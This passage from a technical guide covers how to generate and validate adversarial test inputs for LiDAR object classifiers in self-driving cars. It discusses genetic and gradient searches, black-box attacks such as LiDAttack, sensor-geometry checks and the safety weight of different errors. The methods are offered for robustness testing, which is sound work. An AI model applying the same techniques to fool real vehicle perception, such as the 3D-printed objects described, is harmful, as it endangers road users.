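If shifts on the front range from 0 to 2 cm and a candidate's neighbours have shifts of 0.8 and 1.2 cm, this goal adds 0.2 to its distance. The best and worst candidates on each goal get an infinite distance, so the search keeps the ends of the front first.

Suppose a population of two has produced two children, and the algorithm must keep two of the four. The goals are a small shift, a low lead for the true class and a high variance. The lead is the true class's score minus the highest other score, so a negative lead means the label has changed. The last column gives the 2023 study's summed score, calculated with both weights set to 0.6 and the largest shift in metres as the noise size.

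| Candidate | Largest shift | Lead of true class | Mean variance | Front | Crowding distance | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 cm | 0.70 | 0.005 | 1 | infinite | 120.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 cm | −0.10 | 0.020 | 1 | 3 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 cm | −0.30 | 0.030 | 1 | infinite | 20.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 cm | 0.20 | 0.015 | 2 | not needed | 40.6 |

Candidate 2 dominates candidate 4 on all three goals, which puts 4 in the second front. None of the other three dominates another. Only two of them can survive, so the algorithm chooses by crowding distance, which preserves variety but doesn't measure usefulness to a tester. It keeps 1 and 3 and discards candidate 2, the smallest perturbation that changed the label.

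### What the 2023 study did differently

Unal and colleagues give NSGA-II a single summed score, so its sorting only ranks candidates by that score. A candidate with a better score dominates all those with worse ones, so each front contains one candidate, apart from ties. In the example, the ranking is 3, 2, 4, 1, and the search returns candidate 3, which has the largest shift. The tester does not learn that a smaller shift would also have changed the label. To see another trade-off, the tester must choose new weights and run the search again. Srinivas and Deb (1994), who developed the predecessor of NSGA-II, had already warned that the result of a weighted sum depends largely on its weights.

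The study's pseudocode also keeps the candidates with the smallest crowding distance, the opposite of the standard rule. This would fill the population with near-copies and discard the ends of the front if the search had several goals. It hardly matters with a single score, because crowding distance only decides between candidates in the same front. Unal and colleagues ran the algorithm from an existing Python package, so the mistake is probably only in the pseudocode. The pseudocode also replaces the old population without pooling parents and children, although the text describes the algorithm as elitist.

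A more serious omission is that they do not give the population size or the number of generations. Without these, nobody can repeat the search or tell whether it ran long enough.

### Running the goals separately

*Butterfly Effect Attack* (Doan, Yüksel and Cheng, 2022) used NSGA-II with three separate goals to attack object detectors for camera images. The perturbations had to be small, damage the detections as much as possible, and lie as far as possible from the detected objects. In one street scene, noise on the left side of the image made the detector YOLOv5 miss bicycles on the right. Combining the goals into a single score would have required weighting distance in the image against damage to the detections, and there is no obvious weight to choose.

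A tester can set up a similar search for a LiDAR object:

1. Start with random tables of shifts within the noise budget, plus one table of zeros. Doan and colleagues also included the unperturbed image among their 101 starting candidates.
2. Score every candidate on its largest shift, the lead of the true class and the uncertainty.
3. After each crossover and mutation, pull any point that has moved too far back to the cap. For limits that are harder to enforce directly, such as one on Chamfer distance, Deb and colleagues provide a rule that needs no penalty weight. A candidate within the limits beats one outside them, and between two outside, the one with the smaller violation wins.
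4. Save every candidate that changes the label, whether or not it survives. This prevents the loss of candidates like number 2 in the example.
5. Measure the saved candidates and the final front again with new dropout patterns.

The tester can then choose a candidate according to purpose. Among the candidates that change the label, the one with the smallest shift shows how small a shift can change the classifier's label, and the one with the most negative lead is the most confident mistake. A candidate with high uncertainty and an unchanged label is a near miss that may be useful in retraining.

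Keeping the goals separate also helps the search retain confident mistakes, which the summed score tends to reject when it uses variance. No other candidate can dominate the candidate with the most negative lead, even if that candidate has low variance. That candidate is also at one end of the front, so its crowding distance is infinite.

However, NSGA-II works less well with three goals than with two. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, proved that on a simple test problem with three or more goals, it needs at least exponential time to find the whole front, even with a large population. This is because crowding distance treats each goal independently. When there are only two goals, neighbours on one are also neighbours on the other, since improving one always worsens the other. But with three, two candidates can have almost the same shift and very different leads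 and variances.

The usual remedy is NSGA-III, which replaces crowding distance with reference points spread over the possible trade-offs. According to *A Mathematical Runtime Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III (NSGA-III)* (2022), its developers tested it successfully with 3 to 15 goals. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) instead fixes the crowding distance itself. A tester who needs only a few good failures does not need the whole front. If the cap on shifts already matches the sensor's error, the simplest solution is to drop shift size as a goal, leaving only lead and uncertainty.

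The number of coordinates is a harder problem to solve. Deb and colleagues found that NSGA-II has difficulty when good solutions require many variables to change together, because its crossover and mutation treat each variable separately. They also cite a ten-variable problem on which a simpler genetic algorithm needed a population of about 500 to find the best solution in more than half of its runs. A perturbation of a car has 759 variables, and fooling the classifier may well require moving many points together.

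### Following the gradient of uncertainty

A gradient gives a direction for all 759 numbers at once. Tuna and colleagues measured the mean variance $U$ of an image over 50 dropout runs, then computed how it would change with each pixel. Their simplest attack takes one step of size $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed per pixel:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x U(x)\big).$$

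The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the same amount. The iterative version takes smaller steps of size $\eta$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_\varepsilon\Big(x_t + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x U(x_t)\big)\Big).$$

Clipping returns any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ to the limit. The search stops when the label changes or the steps run out. The hybrid version adds a step along the gradient of the loss $\ell$:

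$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_\varepsilon\Big(x_t + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x U(x_t)\big) + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x_t, y)\big)\Big).$$

A pixel changes by $2\eta$ if the two gradients agree on it and stays the same otherwise. On one image of a handwritten digit, the gradients agreed on 693 of 784 pixels.

Tuna and colleagues perturbed only images that their networks had classified correctly. The table gives the percentage of these whose label changed.

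| Search | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, loss | 47.34 | 59.40 | 70.83 |
| One step, uncertainty | 47.80 | 62.73 | 69.76 |
| Iterative, loss | 82.59 | 82.86 | 88.06 |
| Iterative, uncertainty | 75.68 | 84.71 | 85.57 |
| Iterative, both | 85.40 | 89.92 | 90.03 |

Among the iterative searches, using uncertainty alone worked better than using loss alone on clothing but worse on digits and photographs. Combining the two worked best on all three datasets, improving on loss alone by 2.8, 7.1 and 2.0 percentage points.

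Tuna and colleagues think uncertainty corrects for errors in what the model has learned. In one example, following the loss gradient raised the loss to at most 0.285 and left the label unchanged, while following the uncertainty gradient raised it to 0.811 and reached regions that the model labels wrongly.

Part of the hybrid's advantage may come from its step size, though, because it takes steps twice as large wherever the gradients agree. On another digit, it changed the label after two steps, whereas either gradient alone took four. Doubling the step size might achieve that by itself. A fair comparison would also run the loss search with steps of $2\eta$.

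The formula needs a small change for LiDAR objects because the sign function treats x, y and z separately, while the noise budget limits how far a point moves in space. The search should move each point by $\eta$ in the direction of its own gradient, then pull it back to within $\varepsilon$ of its starting position if it has moved farther. Tuna and colleagues set $\eta$ to a fifth of $\varepsilon$ for the digits. If $\varepsilon$ is 2 cm, the same ratio would give steps of 4 mm.

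PointNet complicates the search because all points except the critical ones have a gradient of zero. These points stay still until the critical ones have moved enough for others to replace them. This matters little for sparse objects, such as a pedestrian with 12 points.

### Why uncertainty can peak beyond the decision boundary

Loss increases as the probability of the true class falls, so a search that maximises loss can continue past the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Variance rises and then falls, and its peak is not necessarily at that boundary.

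Variance across dropout runs can keep rising after an input crosses the decision boundary, because the boundary depends only on the average score and variance measures the spread around it. Suppose a classifier chooses between car and truck. At the boundary, four dropout runs give car scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which average 0.5 and have a variance of 0.005. Just past it, the scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. They average 0.4, so the label is now truck, but the variance has risen to 0.10. Predictive entropy, in contrast, always peaks where the average scores are equal when there are two classes.

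Tuna and colleagues tried to produce confident mistakes by raising uncertainty until the label changed, then lowering it. If uncertainty peaked before the boundary, lowering it pushed the image further into the wrong class. If uncertainty peaked beyond the boundary, the image had not yet reached the peak when the label changed, so lowering uncertainty could push the image back to its original class. The success rate fell from 75.68% to 65.13% on digits, from 84.71% to 71.60% on clothing and from 85.57% to 81.05% on photographs.

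A tester looking for confident mistakes should keep raising the loss after the label changes, and start lowering uncertainty only once the wrong class scores clearly higher than the others. If the goal is instead to find objects the classifier is undecided about, the search can stop at the first label change.

### LiDAttack and black-box search

Without gradients, a tester has to rely on the model's outputs. *LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) attacks LiDAR detectors this way, using a genetic algorithm combined with simulated annealing. It adds 5 to 40 points within 20 cm of an object instead of moving the object's existing points. The added points represent a small 3D-printed object that an attacker could place beside a car or bicycle.

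The search begins with 20 random sets of points. Before testing a set, it builds a solid shape from the points and simulates a LiDAR scan of that shape, so the detector receives only points that laser beams could have produced. It then calculates a fitness score, which it tries to make as large as possible:

$$f = \begin{cases} 1-S & \text{if the detector still recognises the object} \\[4pt] (1-S) + \dfrac{a}{1+d_1} + \dfrac{b}{1+d_2} & \text{if it misses the object} \\[8pt] S + \dfrac{a}{1+d_1} + \dfrac{b}{1+d_2} & \text{if it reports another class.} \end{cases}$$

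Here $S$ is the detector's confidence, $d_1$ is the distance of the added points from the object, and $d_2$ is their distance from one another. The weights $a$ and $b$ can differ between the last two cases. Until the attack succeeds, the search ignores the size of the perturbation and only tries to lower the detector's confidence in the right answer. Once it succeeds, the search also brings the points closer together and closer to the object. If the detector assigns the wrong class, the search also favors higher confidence in that class. A classifier cannot miss an object, so a tester adapting the formula needs only the first and third cases.

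Candidates with a higher fitness are more likely to become parents. Those above the average undergo less crossover and mutation, which protects good solutions.

After each generation, simulated annealing makes small random changes to the survivors. It accepts every improvement and sometimes accepts a worse candidate, so that the search can escape a local optimum. The standard rule accepts a fall in fitness of $\Delta f$ with probability $e^{-\Delta f/T}$. The temperature $T$ starts high and gradually falls, which makes the search less likely to accept worse candidates.

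The published annealing formulas need correcting before reuse. As printed, they always accept a worse candidate and multiply by the temperature instead of dividing by it. The temperatures, which fall from 300 to 1.4, also seem too high. Even at 1.4, the standard rule would accept a 0.1 drop in fitness about 93% of the time, so the search would be close to a random walk.

The attack was still effective. On clearly visible cars in KITTI, adding five points succeeded 70% of the time against the detector PointRCNN and 23% of the time against PV-RCNN++. With 40 points, the rates were 98% and 80%. Cars that were partly hidden or far away, and so had fewer points of their own, were easier to attack. In KITTI's hardest category, adding five points succeeded against PV-RCNN++ on 58% of cars.

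Gkillas and colleagues later included a version of LiDAttack in LiDAR-SHIELD. This version added 20 points within half a metre of each target's box and could query the detector at most 1,000 times per target. It reduced the mean average precision of SECOND on KITTI from 70.43 to 52.51, a loss of about a quarter. With the original population of 20, that query limit would allow only 50 generations instead of the original 1,000, so a longer search might reduce precision further.

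Adding points imitates clutter beside the object rather than errors in measuring it, and a point 20 cm from a car is far outside a 2 cm cap. These results therefore do not show how a classifier responds to sensor noise. To test that, a tester can use the same genetic search to choose shifts of existing points.

### What each search costs

The number of model runs per object is the product of the numbers of candidates, generations and dropout runs. The table compares the earlier example of 500,000 runs with other searches.

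| Search | Settings | Model runs per object |
|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II with uncertainty | 100 candidates, 100 generations, 50 dropout runs | 500,000 |
| NSGA-II without dropout, as in Doan and colleagues | 101 candidates, 100 generations | about 10,000 per image |
| LiDAttack in LiDAR-SHIELD | query limit | up to 1,000 |
| Uncertainty gradient, as in Tuna and colleagues | 10 steps, 50 dropout runs | 500, plus their gradients |
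| Loss gradient | 10 steps | 10, plus their gradients |

Computing a gradient typically takes about twice as long as the run itself, so the uncertainty gradient takes as long as roughly 1,500 runs. The genetic search in the first row still takes more than 300 times as long, and needs five billion runs for 10,000 objects.

Genetic and gradient searches can differ less in time than in number of model runs, because a graphics processor can evaluate a whole generation of a genetic search at once, while gradient steps must run one after another. The small dense network in the 2023 study would benefit particularly from this parallel evaluation. Even so, Unal and colleagues say NSGA-II takes a long time to generate uncertain examples. They add that a loss-based method performs similarly and runs faster, but give no timings. The 2021 image results also suggest the two approaches find similar numbers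 of failures.

Gradient searches differ greatly in speed too. The attack by Chen, Li and colleagues, which adapts the step size to each object, took an average of 0.26 seconds per ModelNet40 shape on PointNet. The 2018 attack by Xiang and colleagues took 94 seconds in the same tests. Both changed the predicted label of every shape, and the faster attack altered the shapes less. It also succeeded on 99.3% of real indoor scans with missing parts and background clutter, which resemble LiDAR objects more closely than clean digital shapes.

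Those success rates depend on a generous cap, which let each coordinate change by up to 0.16 in a unit cube, or 72 cm if a 4.5-metre car filled the cube's length. The average perturbation of the ModelNet40 shapes was much smaller, with points on such a car typically moving about 2.5 cm. A strict 2 cm cap would probably lower the success rates.

A genetic search needs fewer classifier runs if the tester measures uncertainty for only the most promising candidates. For the search in the first row of the table, running each candidate once without dropout takes 10,000 runs, and measuring uncertainty for the ten most promising candidates in each generation adds 50,000. The total of 60,000 is 88% less than measuring uncertainty for every candidate would take, but the search may miss uncertain candidates for which the classifier still favors the true class by a wide margin.

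### Choosing a search

For a developer testing an in-house classifier, a gradient search on the loss is the best method to try first. The 2023 method requires enough access to switch dropout on during prediction, and a developer with that access can normally compute gradients too. Repeating the search from several random starting positions within the budget makes it less likely to get stuck. Adding the uncertainty gradient makes each step take about 50 times as much computation, which is worthwhile mainly when the tester wants objects the classifier is uncertain about for retraining.

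NSGA-II with separate goals suits a closer study of a few dozen objects, where the tester wants to see how much extra shift is needed for a clearer failure. It also works when some part of the process has no useful gradient, such as deleting points or simulating a laser scan. The tester can include the result of a gradient search in the first population, so the genetic search doesn't have to find a failure from scratch.

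If only the model's outputs are available, the remaining option is a black-box search like LiDAttack. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that the classifier is robust, especially after only 1,000 queries.

Two comparisons help to expose a weak search. The first tests random shifts with the same noise budget and number of model runs as the genetic algorithm. If they find as many failures, the algorithm's added complexity has brought no benefit. Unal and colleagues report no such comparison. The second runs a black-box search on a sample of the objects that survived the gradient search. An extremely confident classifier can have gradients close to zero, which give a gradient search almost no direction to follow. If the black-box search finds failures within the same noise budget, the gradient search has missed them, and the tester should fix the gradient search before calling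 the classifier robust.

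## Checking that each input is a valid test

When a search finds points that make the classifier fail, the failure reveals a fault only if the input is a valid test. The points must still match the object's original label, and a LiDAR sensor must be able to record them. An input can meet one condition without the other. If the search turns a pedestrian's points into a realistic scan of a cyclist, a sensor could record the result, but the label "pedestrian" would be wrong. If it moves a point on a car door sideways into the gap between two laser beams, the car is still recognisable, but the sensor could not have measured that point.

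Unal and colleagues say they want more realistic driving test sets, but they report no check of either condition. Their search adds noise to every coordinate, and they assume that the original label still holds, so an unknown share of their inputs may be invalid.

### When uncertainty is the right answer

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a valid input as one to which a human expert can confidently assign one of the classifier's classes. A search for maximum uncertainty tends to produce inputs that don't meet this definition. Suppose a cyclist seen from behind returns 17 points, and only three of them, on the handlebars and rear wheel, distinguish the cyclist from a pedestrian. The quickest way to raise uncertainty is to move those three points inwards. If half the real objects that return the resulting points are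 pedestrians and half are cyclists, the best possible classifier gives each class a score of 0.5, because confidently choosing "cyclist" would be wrong half the time. Its predictive entropy is then 0.69 nats, the maximum for two classes, even though it has made no mistake.

A label change is not evidence of a fault in the classifier if the perturbed points no longer contain enough information to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian. For such an object, scores of 0.51 for pedestrian and 0.49 for cyclist are almost exactly right, even though the person in the original scan was a cyclist.

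Mean variance creates less of this pressure than entropy, so the risk is greater if the 2023 study used entropy, as its reported values suggest. A small noise budget reduces the risk, since moving points by 2 cm won't make a truck look like a pedestrian. It may still make an object ambiguous if the object has few points and was nearly ambiguous already.

### How often generated tests are invalid

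Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on three image classification tasks and asked 220 people to label the generated images. The table gives the percentage of valid images that kept their original label.

| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 92 | 79 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 99 | 50 | 95 |
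| Sinvad | Input to a generative model | 58 | 9 | 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Layers of a generative model | 54 | 46 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | Outlines of digits | 93 | 9 | not tested |

On house numbers, the average was only 38%. In most of the apparent failures there, the people labelling the images judged that the digit itself had changed. Sinvad's images were mostly convincing house numbers, but they usually showed a different digit from the original.

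Of these methods, DLFuzz is the closest to moving LiDAR points because it adds slight noise to pixels. Even so, half of the valid house-number images it produced no longer matched their original labels. These images are small and blurry, so some may have been hard to read before any change. Distant LiDAR objects may also be hard to recognize before any change. The study includes a warning about label loss but gives no rate for point clouds.

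Automatic validators are faster than people but don't check whether an input still shows the intended object. The two that Riccio and Tonella tested use a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images, and they reject any input that the network rebuilds badly. They accepted 84% of the generated images as valid, and their results matched human judgments 78% of the time. One of them accepted every house number generated by Sinvad, because it checks whether an image resembles the training data and not which digit it shows. The validators also rejected nearly all of the black-and-white house numbers generated by DeepJanus, although people considered 61% of them valid. A similar validator for LiDAR might discard unusual but real objects, which the classifier's training is likely to have missed.

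### What a LiDAR can record

With the sensor at the origin, a measured point is

$$p = R\,(\cos\omega\cos\alpha,\; \cos\omega\sin\alpha,\; \sin\omega),$$

where $R$ is its distance and $\alpha$ and $\omega$ are the horizontal and vertical angles of the beam. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs*, build their attack on this geometry. The sensor determines the angles, including a fixed set of 64 vertical ones in the model they consider. In the usual operating mode, each beam records at most one point, the strongest return. Their search therefore changes only $R$.

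A tester can impose the same limit on any search by keeping only the part of each shift that lies along the beam:

$$\delta_{\text{beam}} = (\delta\cdot u)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{p}{\|p\|}.$$

For a point straight ahead of the sensor, a shift of 1 cm forward and 1.7 cm sideways becomes 1 cm forward. An average KITTI car then has 253 adjustable numbers instead of 759.

Moving points freely in x, y and z violates the sensor's geometry most at close range. A sideways shift of 2 cm changes a point's angle by 0.06 degrees at 20 metres, about six times the angular accuracy Ouster gives for the OS2. At 5 metres the change is 0.23 degrees. The horizontal step between measurements in the Waymo data is only 0.14 degrees, according to Zhang and colleagues, so the point would land past its neighbour's position. Some attacks still move points freely, such as the white-box attack of Gkillas and colleagues.

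Attacks can still find many failures when every point must lie on a LiDAR beam. Yang and colleagues added fewer than 100 points above each of 100 KITTI objects per class. This hid 84% of the cars and all the pedestrians and cyclists from the detector PointPillars, and about half of each class from another detector, SECOND. They didn't repeat the attack without the constraint, so the results don't show how many failures it rules out. They also added points rather than moving the object's own. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* moves existing points but keeps them on their beams. It divides the view into wedges one degree wide and attacks the most influential ones first. Perturbing 30 wedges made PointPillars miss every nearby car, compared with 50 when the wedges were chosen at random.

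A point cloud can have every point on a LiDAR beam and still not match any possible object. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* that each LiDAR point is where a beam meets a surface, so valid scans make up only a small part of all possible point clouds. A dent in a car door moves all the points on it together. If neighbouring points instead move 10 cm in opposite directions, they form a jagged surface that no car door has. Sensor noise could explain opposite shifts of 1 or 2 cm, but not 10 cm.

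Cao and colleagues change the surface of a 3D model and simulate the scan. They take the beam directions from a real recording, calculate where each beam first hits the object, and delete the background points behind it. They also 3D-printed their objects, which misled the LiDAR system of a moving car. This approach suits large changes in shape, but it needs a complete 3D model, and an object cropped from a LiDAR scan includes only the side that faced the sensor.

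Nearer surfaces must also hide farther ones. Zhang and colleagues enforce this by sorting all points into a grid with 2,651 horizontal steps and 64 beams. They discard an added point if it lies behind everything else in its cell. If it is the nearest, it replaces the points behind it, though in 1% of cases they keep one of those points as a second return. A tester who adds points or moves them sideways needs the same check, using the full scan because another object may block the view. Small shifts along the beam leave one point per beam and rarely cause a conflict.

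Real scans do not follow these rules perfectly. *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, a 2023 paper on LiDAR simulation, lists missing points, multiple echoes and spurious returns among the differences between real and simulated data. A check that allows none of these would reject some genuine recordings.

### Keeping the shape plausible during the search

Many methods discourage stray points by adding a penalty to the objective. One method penalises points far from their nearest neighbours, and the method of Wen and colleagues penalises changes in local curvature. Lou, Jia and colleagues explain in *Hide in Thicket* why some stray points remain. The search calculates each point's shift separately, so when an object is hard to misclassify, moving a few points far out of place can improve the objective despite the penalty.

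An outlier filter shows how much an attack depends on such points. The standard filter deletes a point if its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours exceeds

$$\mu + a\,s,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of this distance over the whole object, and $a$ sets how strict the filter is. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model*, used $k=2$ and $a=1.1$ on ModelNet40 shapes. The table gives the percentage of shapes that each network misclassified before and after filtering.

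| Method | PointNet | DGCNN | PointConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on Euclidean length | 100 → 14 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 18 |
| Penalty on curvature changes | 100 → 43 | 100 → 56 | 96 → 18 |
| Diffusion model | 94 → 93 | 95 → 95 | 95 → 93 |

The search finds almost as many failures with the curvature penalty as without it, but on PointNet more than half of them disappear once the filter removes stray points. The diffusion model finds slightly fewer failures at first, but nearly all of them remain after filtering.

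A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic shapes in small steps. Zhao and colleagues guide these steps with the features of shapes from other classes, so the original label may no longer fit. A chair given features of a sofa may be smooth and free of outliers but no longer clearly a chair. They limit the change with a version of Chamfer distance, but a small distance doesn't guarantee that a person would still give the shape its original label. Their shapes are also clean digital models. On real driving data, an earlier diffusion model produced ambiguous cars and noisy backgrounds, according to *Towards Realistic Scene Generation with LiDAR Diffusion Models* (2024). *Range-EDIT* (2025) works on range images, which store distances in a grid of beam directions and so make the one-point-per-beam rule easy to keep.

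Lou and colleagues instead bend small regions of the surface smoothly, so that neighbouring points move together. They choose regions that strongly affect the classifier and whose curvature already varies a lot, which makes people less likely to notice a change. The method changed PointNet's label for every ModelNet40 shape. By one measure, its distortion was 0.47, compared with 1.71 for the curvature penalty and 2.31 for the nearest-neighbour penalty. The nearest-neighbour penalty still kept points closest together, as it is designed to do.

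Requiring deformations to be smooth rules out few failures on dense shapes, but the method transfers poorly to sparse LiDAR objects, since 12 points are too few to estimate how an object's curvature varies. Deforming the most complex parts of an object may also remove the evidence for its label, such as a bicycle's wheels and handlebars.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, based their test inputs on interference recorded by a real sensor. They sprayed water mist around a car 10 metres from a 32-beam LiDAR, and released smoke around it in separate recordings. The mist cut the number of points on the car from 757 to between 274 and 325. They trained a generative model on the recordings, added its mist and smoke to cars in KITTI and nuScenes, and kept only the nearest point in each pixel of a range image. The generated mist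 made detectors miss 83 to 95% of the cars they had found without it.

The method preserves the sensor's geometry, and a car with about 300 points left is probably still recognisable, but a pedestrian reduced from 12 points to 5 may not be. The high success rates come from a much larger change than a few centimetres of noise, so they are not comparable with the results of point-shifting attacks. Mist on two sides of the car defeated the detector TED 87% of the time, compared with 55 to 61% for other placements. A tester who uses only mist will miss failures caused by small measurement errors.

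### A checking procedure

1. **Test the checks on real objects.** Run every automatic check on unperturbed scans first. If it rejects many of them, loosen it. The outlier filter with $a=1.1$ would delete about 14% of the points on an ordinary object if the neighbour distances were normally distributed, so having some outliers cannot be grounds for rejection.

2. **Check beams and occlusion.** Return each object to its original position relative to the sensor and compare every point's angles with those of its beam. Remove points that a nearer surface would hide, then classify the object again. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025) notes that perturbations made in 3D often lose their effect when projected into a range image, partly because of rounding. If the failure disappears, reject the input.

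3. **Apply the outlier filter.** Filter both the original and the perturbed object. Keep the failure only if the classifier gets the filtered original right and the filtered perturbed version wrong. Otherwise, the filter itself may have caused the error, which is a particular danger with sparse objects.

4. **Remove near-duplicates.** A genetic search can return hundreds of versions of the same car that differ by millimetres. Keep one per object and wrong class, such as the one with the smallest shift. Treat crops of the same vehicle from neighbouring frames as one object.

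5. **Ask people to label a sample.** Show two people each set of points at its real scale, without the original label or the classifier's answer. Let them choose any of the classes or "cannot tell", and mix in unperturbed objects. If people cannot identify the original either, the object was unsuitable for the test. Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which their two assessors disagreed, which removed 24 to 32% of the house numbers from each generator. A search for uncertainty should count disagreement as a rejection, because it is a sign of ambiguity.

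6. **Report the rejections at every stage.** Suppose a classifier gets 6,200 objects right before the search, and reviewers find that 80 of a random sample of 100 inputs kept their label.

| Stage | Objects left | Share of the 6,200 |
|---|---|---|
| The search changes the label | 3,100 | 50% |
| The failure passes the beam and occlusion checks | 1,900 | 31% |
| The failure survives the outlier filter | 1,500 | 24% |
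| The points still support the label (estimate) | 1,200 | 19% |

The label-change rate to report is 19%, with a margin of about two percentage points either way because the sample is small. The classifier may still fail on an object whose input was rejected, because the search may have found an invalid failure and missed a valid one. The tester should therefore repeat the search on these objects, allowing each point to move only along its beam. Listing the rejections by class also shows whether the search mainly distorts small objects with few points.

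## Reading the failures and judging whether they matter for driving

Once the invalid inputs are removed, the tester has a list of genuine classifier errors. The number of errors depends on the noise budget and the strength of the search, but their importance depends on what a car would do with each wrong answer. Unal and colleagues don't report a label-change rate for their generated inputs or a confusion table, which would count how often the classifier takes one class for another. They treat the most uncertain inputs as the most critical to test, which helps to find a classifier's weak spots but doesn't rank failures by danger. For example, being unsure whether a distant vehicle is a truck or a bus is mostly harmless, while confidently ignoring a nearby pedestrian is dangerous.

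### What to report

The label-change rate covers only objects that the classifier got right at the start. Accuracy after perturbation also depends on how many those were:

$$\text{accuracy after} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{label-change rate}),$$

if objects that were wrong at the start still count as wrong. Suppose a search changes the label of 20% of the eligible objects for the dense network in the 2023 study, which had a clean accuracy of 62%, and 35% for the PointNet, which had 85%. Accuracy falls to about 50% for the dense network and 55% for PointNet. PointNet is still the better classifier under perturbation, although the search changed a larger share of its labels. A report therefore needs both numbers at every noise budget.

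Chandorkar and colleagues apply the same exclusion to detectors, because counting objects that a detector already missed on the clean scan inflates the attack's success. They also count an attack as successful if the class stays right but the detector's confidence drops below 0.15. Unstable confidence makes detections flicker from one scan to the next, which harms object tracking. A classifier report can include a similar figure, the share of objects that keep their label but whose highest score falls below the threshold the driving software uses. This would show how many of the near misses the 2023 method looks for could affect a car.

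Testers should also split results by distance and by number of points, preferably in one table, because the two are easy to confuse. If objects with few points fail at every distance, the classifier lacks information, and combining several scans may help. If distant objects fail more often than nearby objects with the same number of points, there is another cause, such as too few distant examples in the training data.

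The cells of such tables soon contain too few objects to give a precise rate. If 3 of 10 distant pedestrians change label, the rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Every percentage should therefore appear with the number of objects it is based on.

### Random noise of equal size

A fair random baseline shifts each point by the same distance as the search did, but in a random direction. Shifts spread evenly through a ball with a radius of 2 cm would be too small, because they average only 1.5 cm, while a search tends to push points to the full 2 cm.

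The distribution of the noise matters even when the limit is the same. In SORBET, Pham and colleagues moved the points on labelled obstacles by at most 2 cm. Uniform noise shifted none of PointPillars' detections by more than 10 cm in any dimension, while Gaussian noise shifted 409 by more than that. The researchers suggest reasons why noise confined to the obstacles has less effect, but these do not fully explain the count of zero.

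A tester can draw random noise once per object or many times. One draw per object estimates how often random noise of that size causes an error. The best of 1,000 draws shows how often random sampling finds an error with as many attempts as the search had. If a single draw changes 1% of labels, the best of 1,000 draws changes 12%, and the search changes 30%, then the classifier rarely fails under random noise, and the search finds failures that random sampling misses with the same number of attempts.

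Some models also produce different outputs for identical input. Pham and colleagues found that results from the detector PointRCNN could differ by up to seven obstacles between repeated runs, so they ran every model five times and averaged the results. A classifier with dropout switched on has the same problem. Classifying the unperturbed objects twice shows how many labels change without any perturbation.

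### Why some wrong labels matter more

If a classifier labels a truck a car, the driving system still detects a solid object there and will still brake or steer around it. But the mistake can affect how the system predicts the vehicle's movement, since a truck turns more widely and takes longer to stop. According to Pham and colleagues, Baidu's Apollo driving software has a separate path-prediction model for each combination of obstacle type and traffic scenario. A wrong label can therefore lead the system to use the wrong model. This is more likely when a pedestrian is labeled a vehicle than when a truck is labeled a car, because a system may use one model for all vehicles.

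If the system classifies a pedestrian as background, the pedestrian disappears from its list of obstacles. The system then doesn't predict the pedestrian's path, and it has no reason to brake unless another sensor or an earlier scan detected the pedestrian.

The classifier in the 2023 study cannot make this second mistake, because it has no background class. A tester can include such errors in a classifier test by adding a class for poles, bushes and walls, or by treating an object as lost when its highest score falls below the system's threshold.

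One classifier can be much more dangerous than another with the same label-change rate. Suppose each classifies 600 objects correctly, including 200 pedestrians, and the search changes 60 labels for each.

| Label change | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Truck to car | 50 | 10 |
| Pedestrian to cyclist | 8 | 20 |
| Pedestrian to background | 2 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

Both have a rate of 10%, but X loses 1% of its pedestrians and Y loses 15%. A single average would rate them equal.

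Chandorkar and colleagues group pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as safety-critical classes because they are the most involved in accidents and the most likely to die in them. When an attack added points to nuScenes scans, the detector CenterPoint lost 3.9% of its average precision on cars but 21.9% on the safety-critical group, so reporting only the result for cars would have understated the attack's effect.

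Separating mislabelled objects from undetected ones also helps. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari count missed objects once by class and once regardless of class. A pedestrian labelled as a car is missed in the first count but found in the second. As they strengthened their perturbations, misses rose faster for pedestrians and for cyclists than for all objects combined. Some of these pedestrians and cyclists may therefore have been mislabelled rather than undetected. The comparison cannot confirm this, because cars make up most of the objects in the combined count.

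The distance and duration of an error also matter. At 50 km/h, a car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres. An error at 80 metres leaves time for later scans to correct it, but one at 15 metres does not. At ten scans per second, the car travels 1.4 metres during an error that lasts one scan and 14 metres during one that lasts a second.

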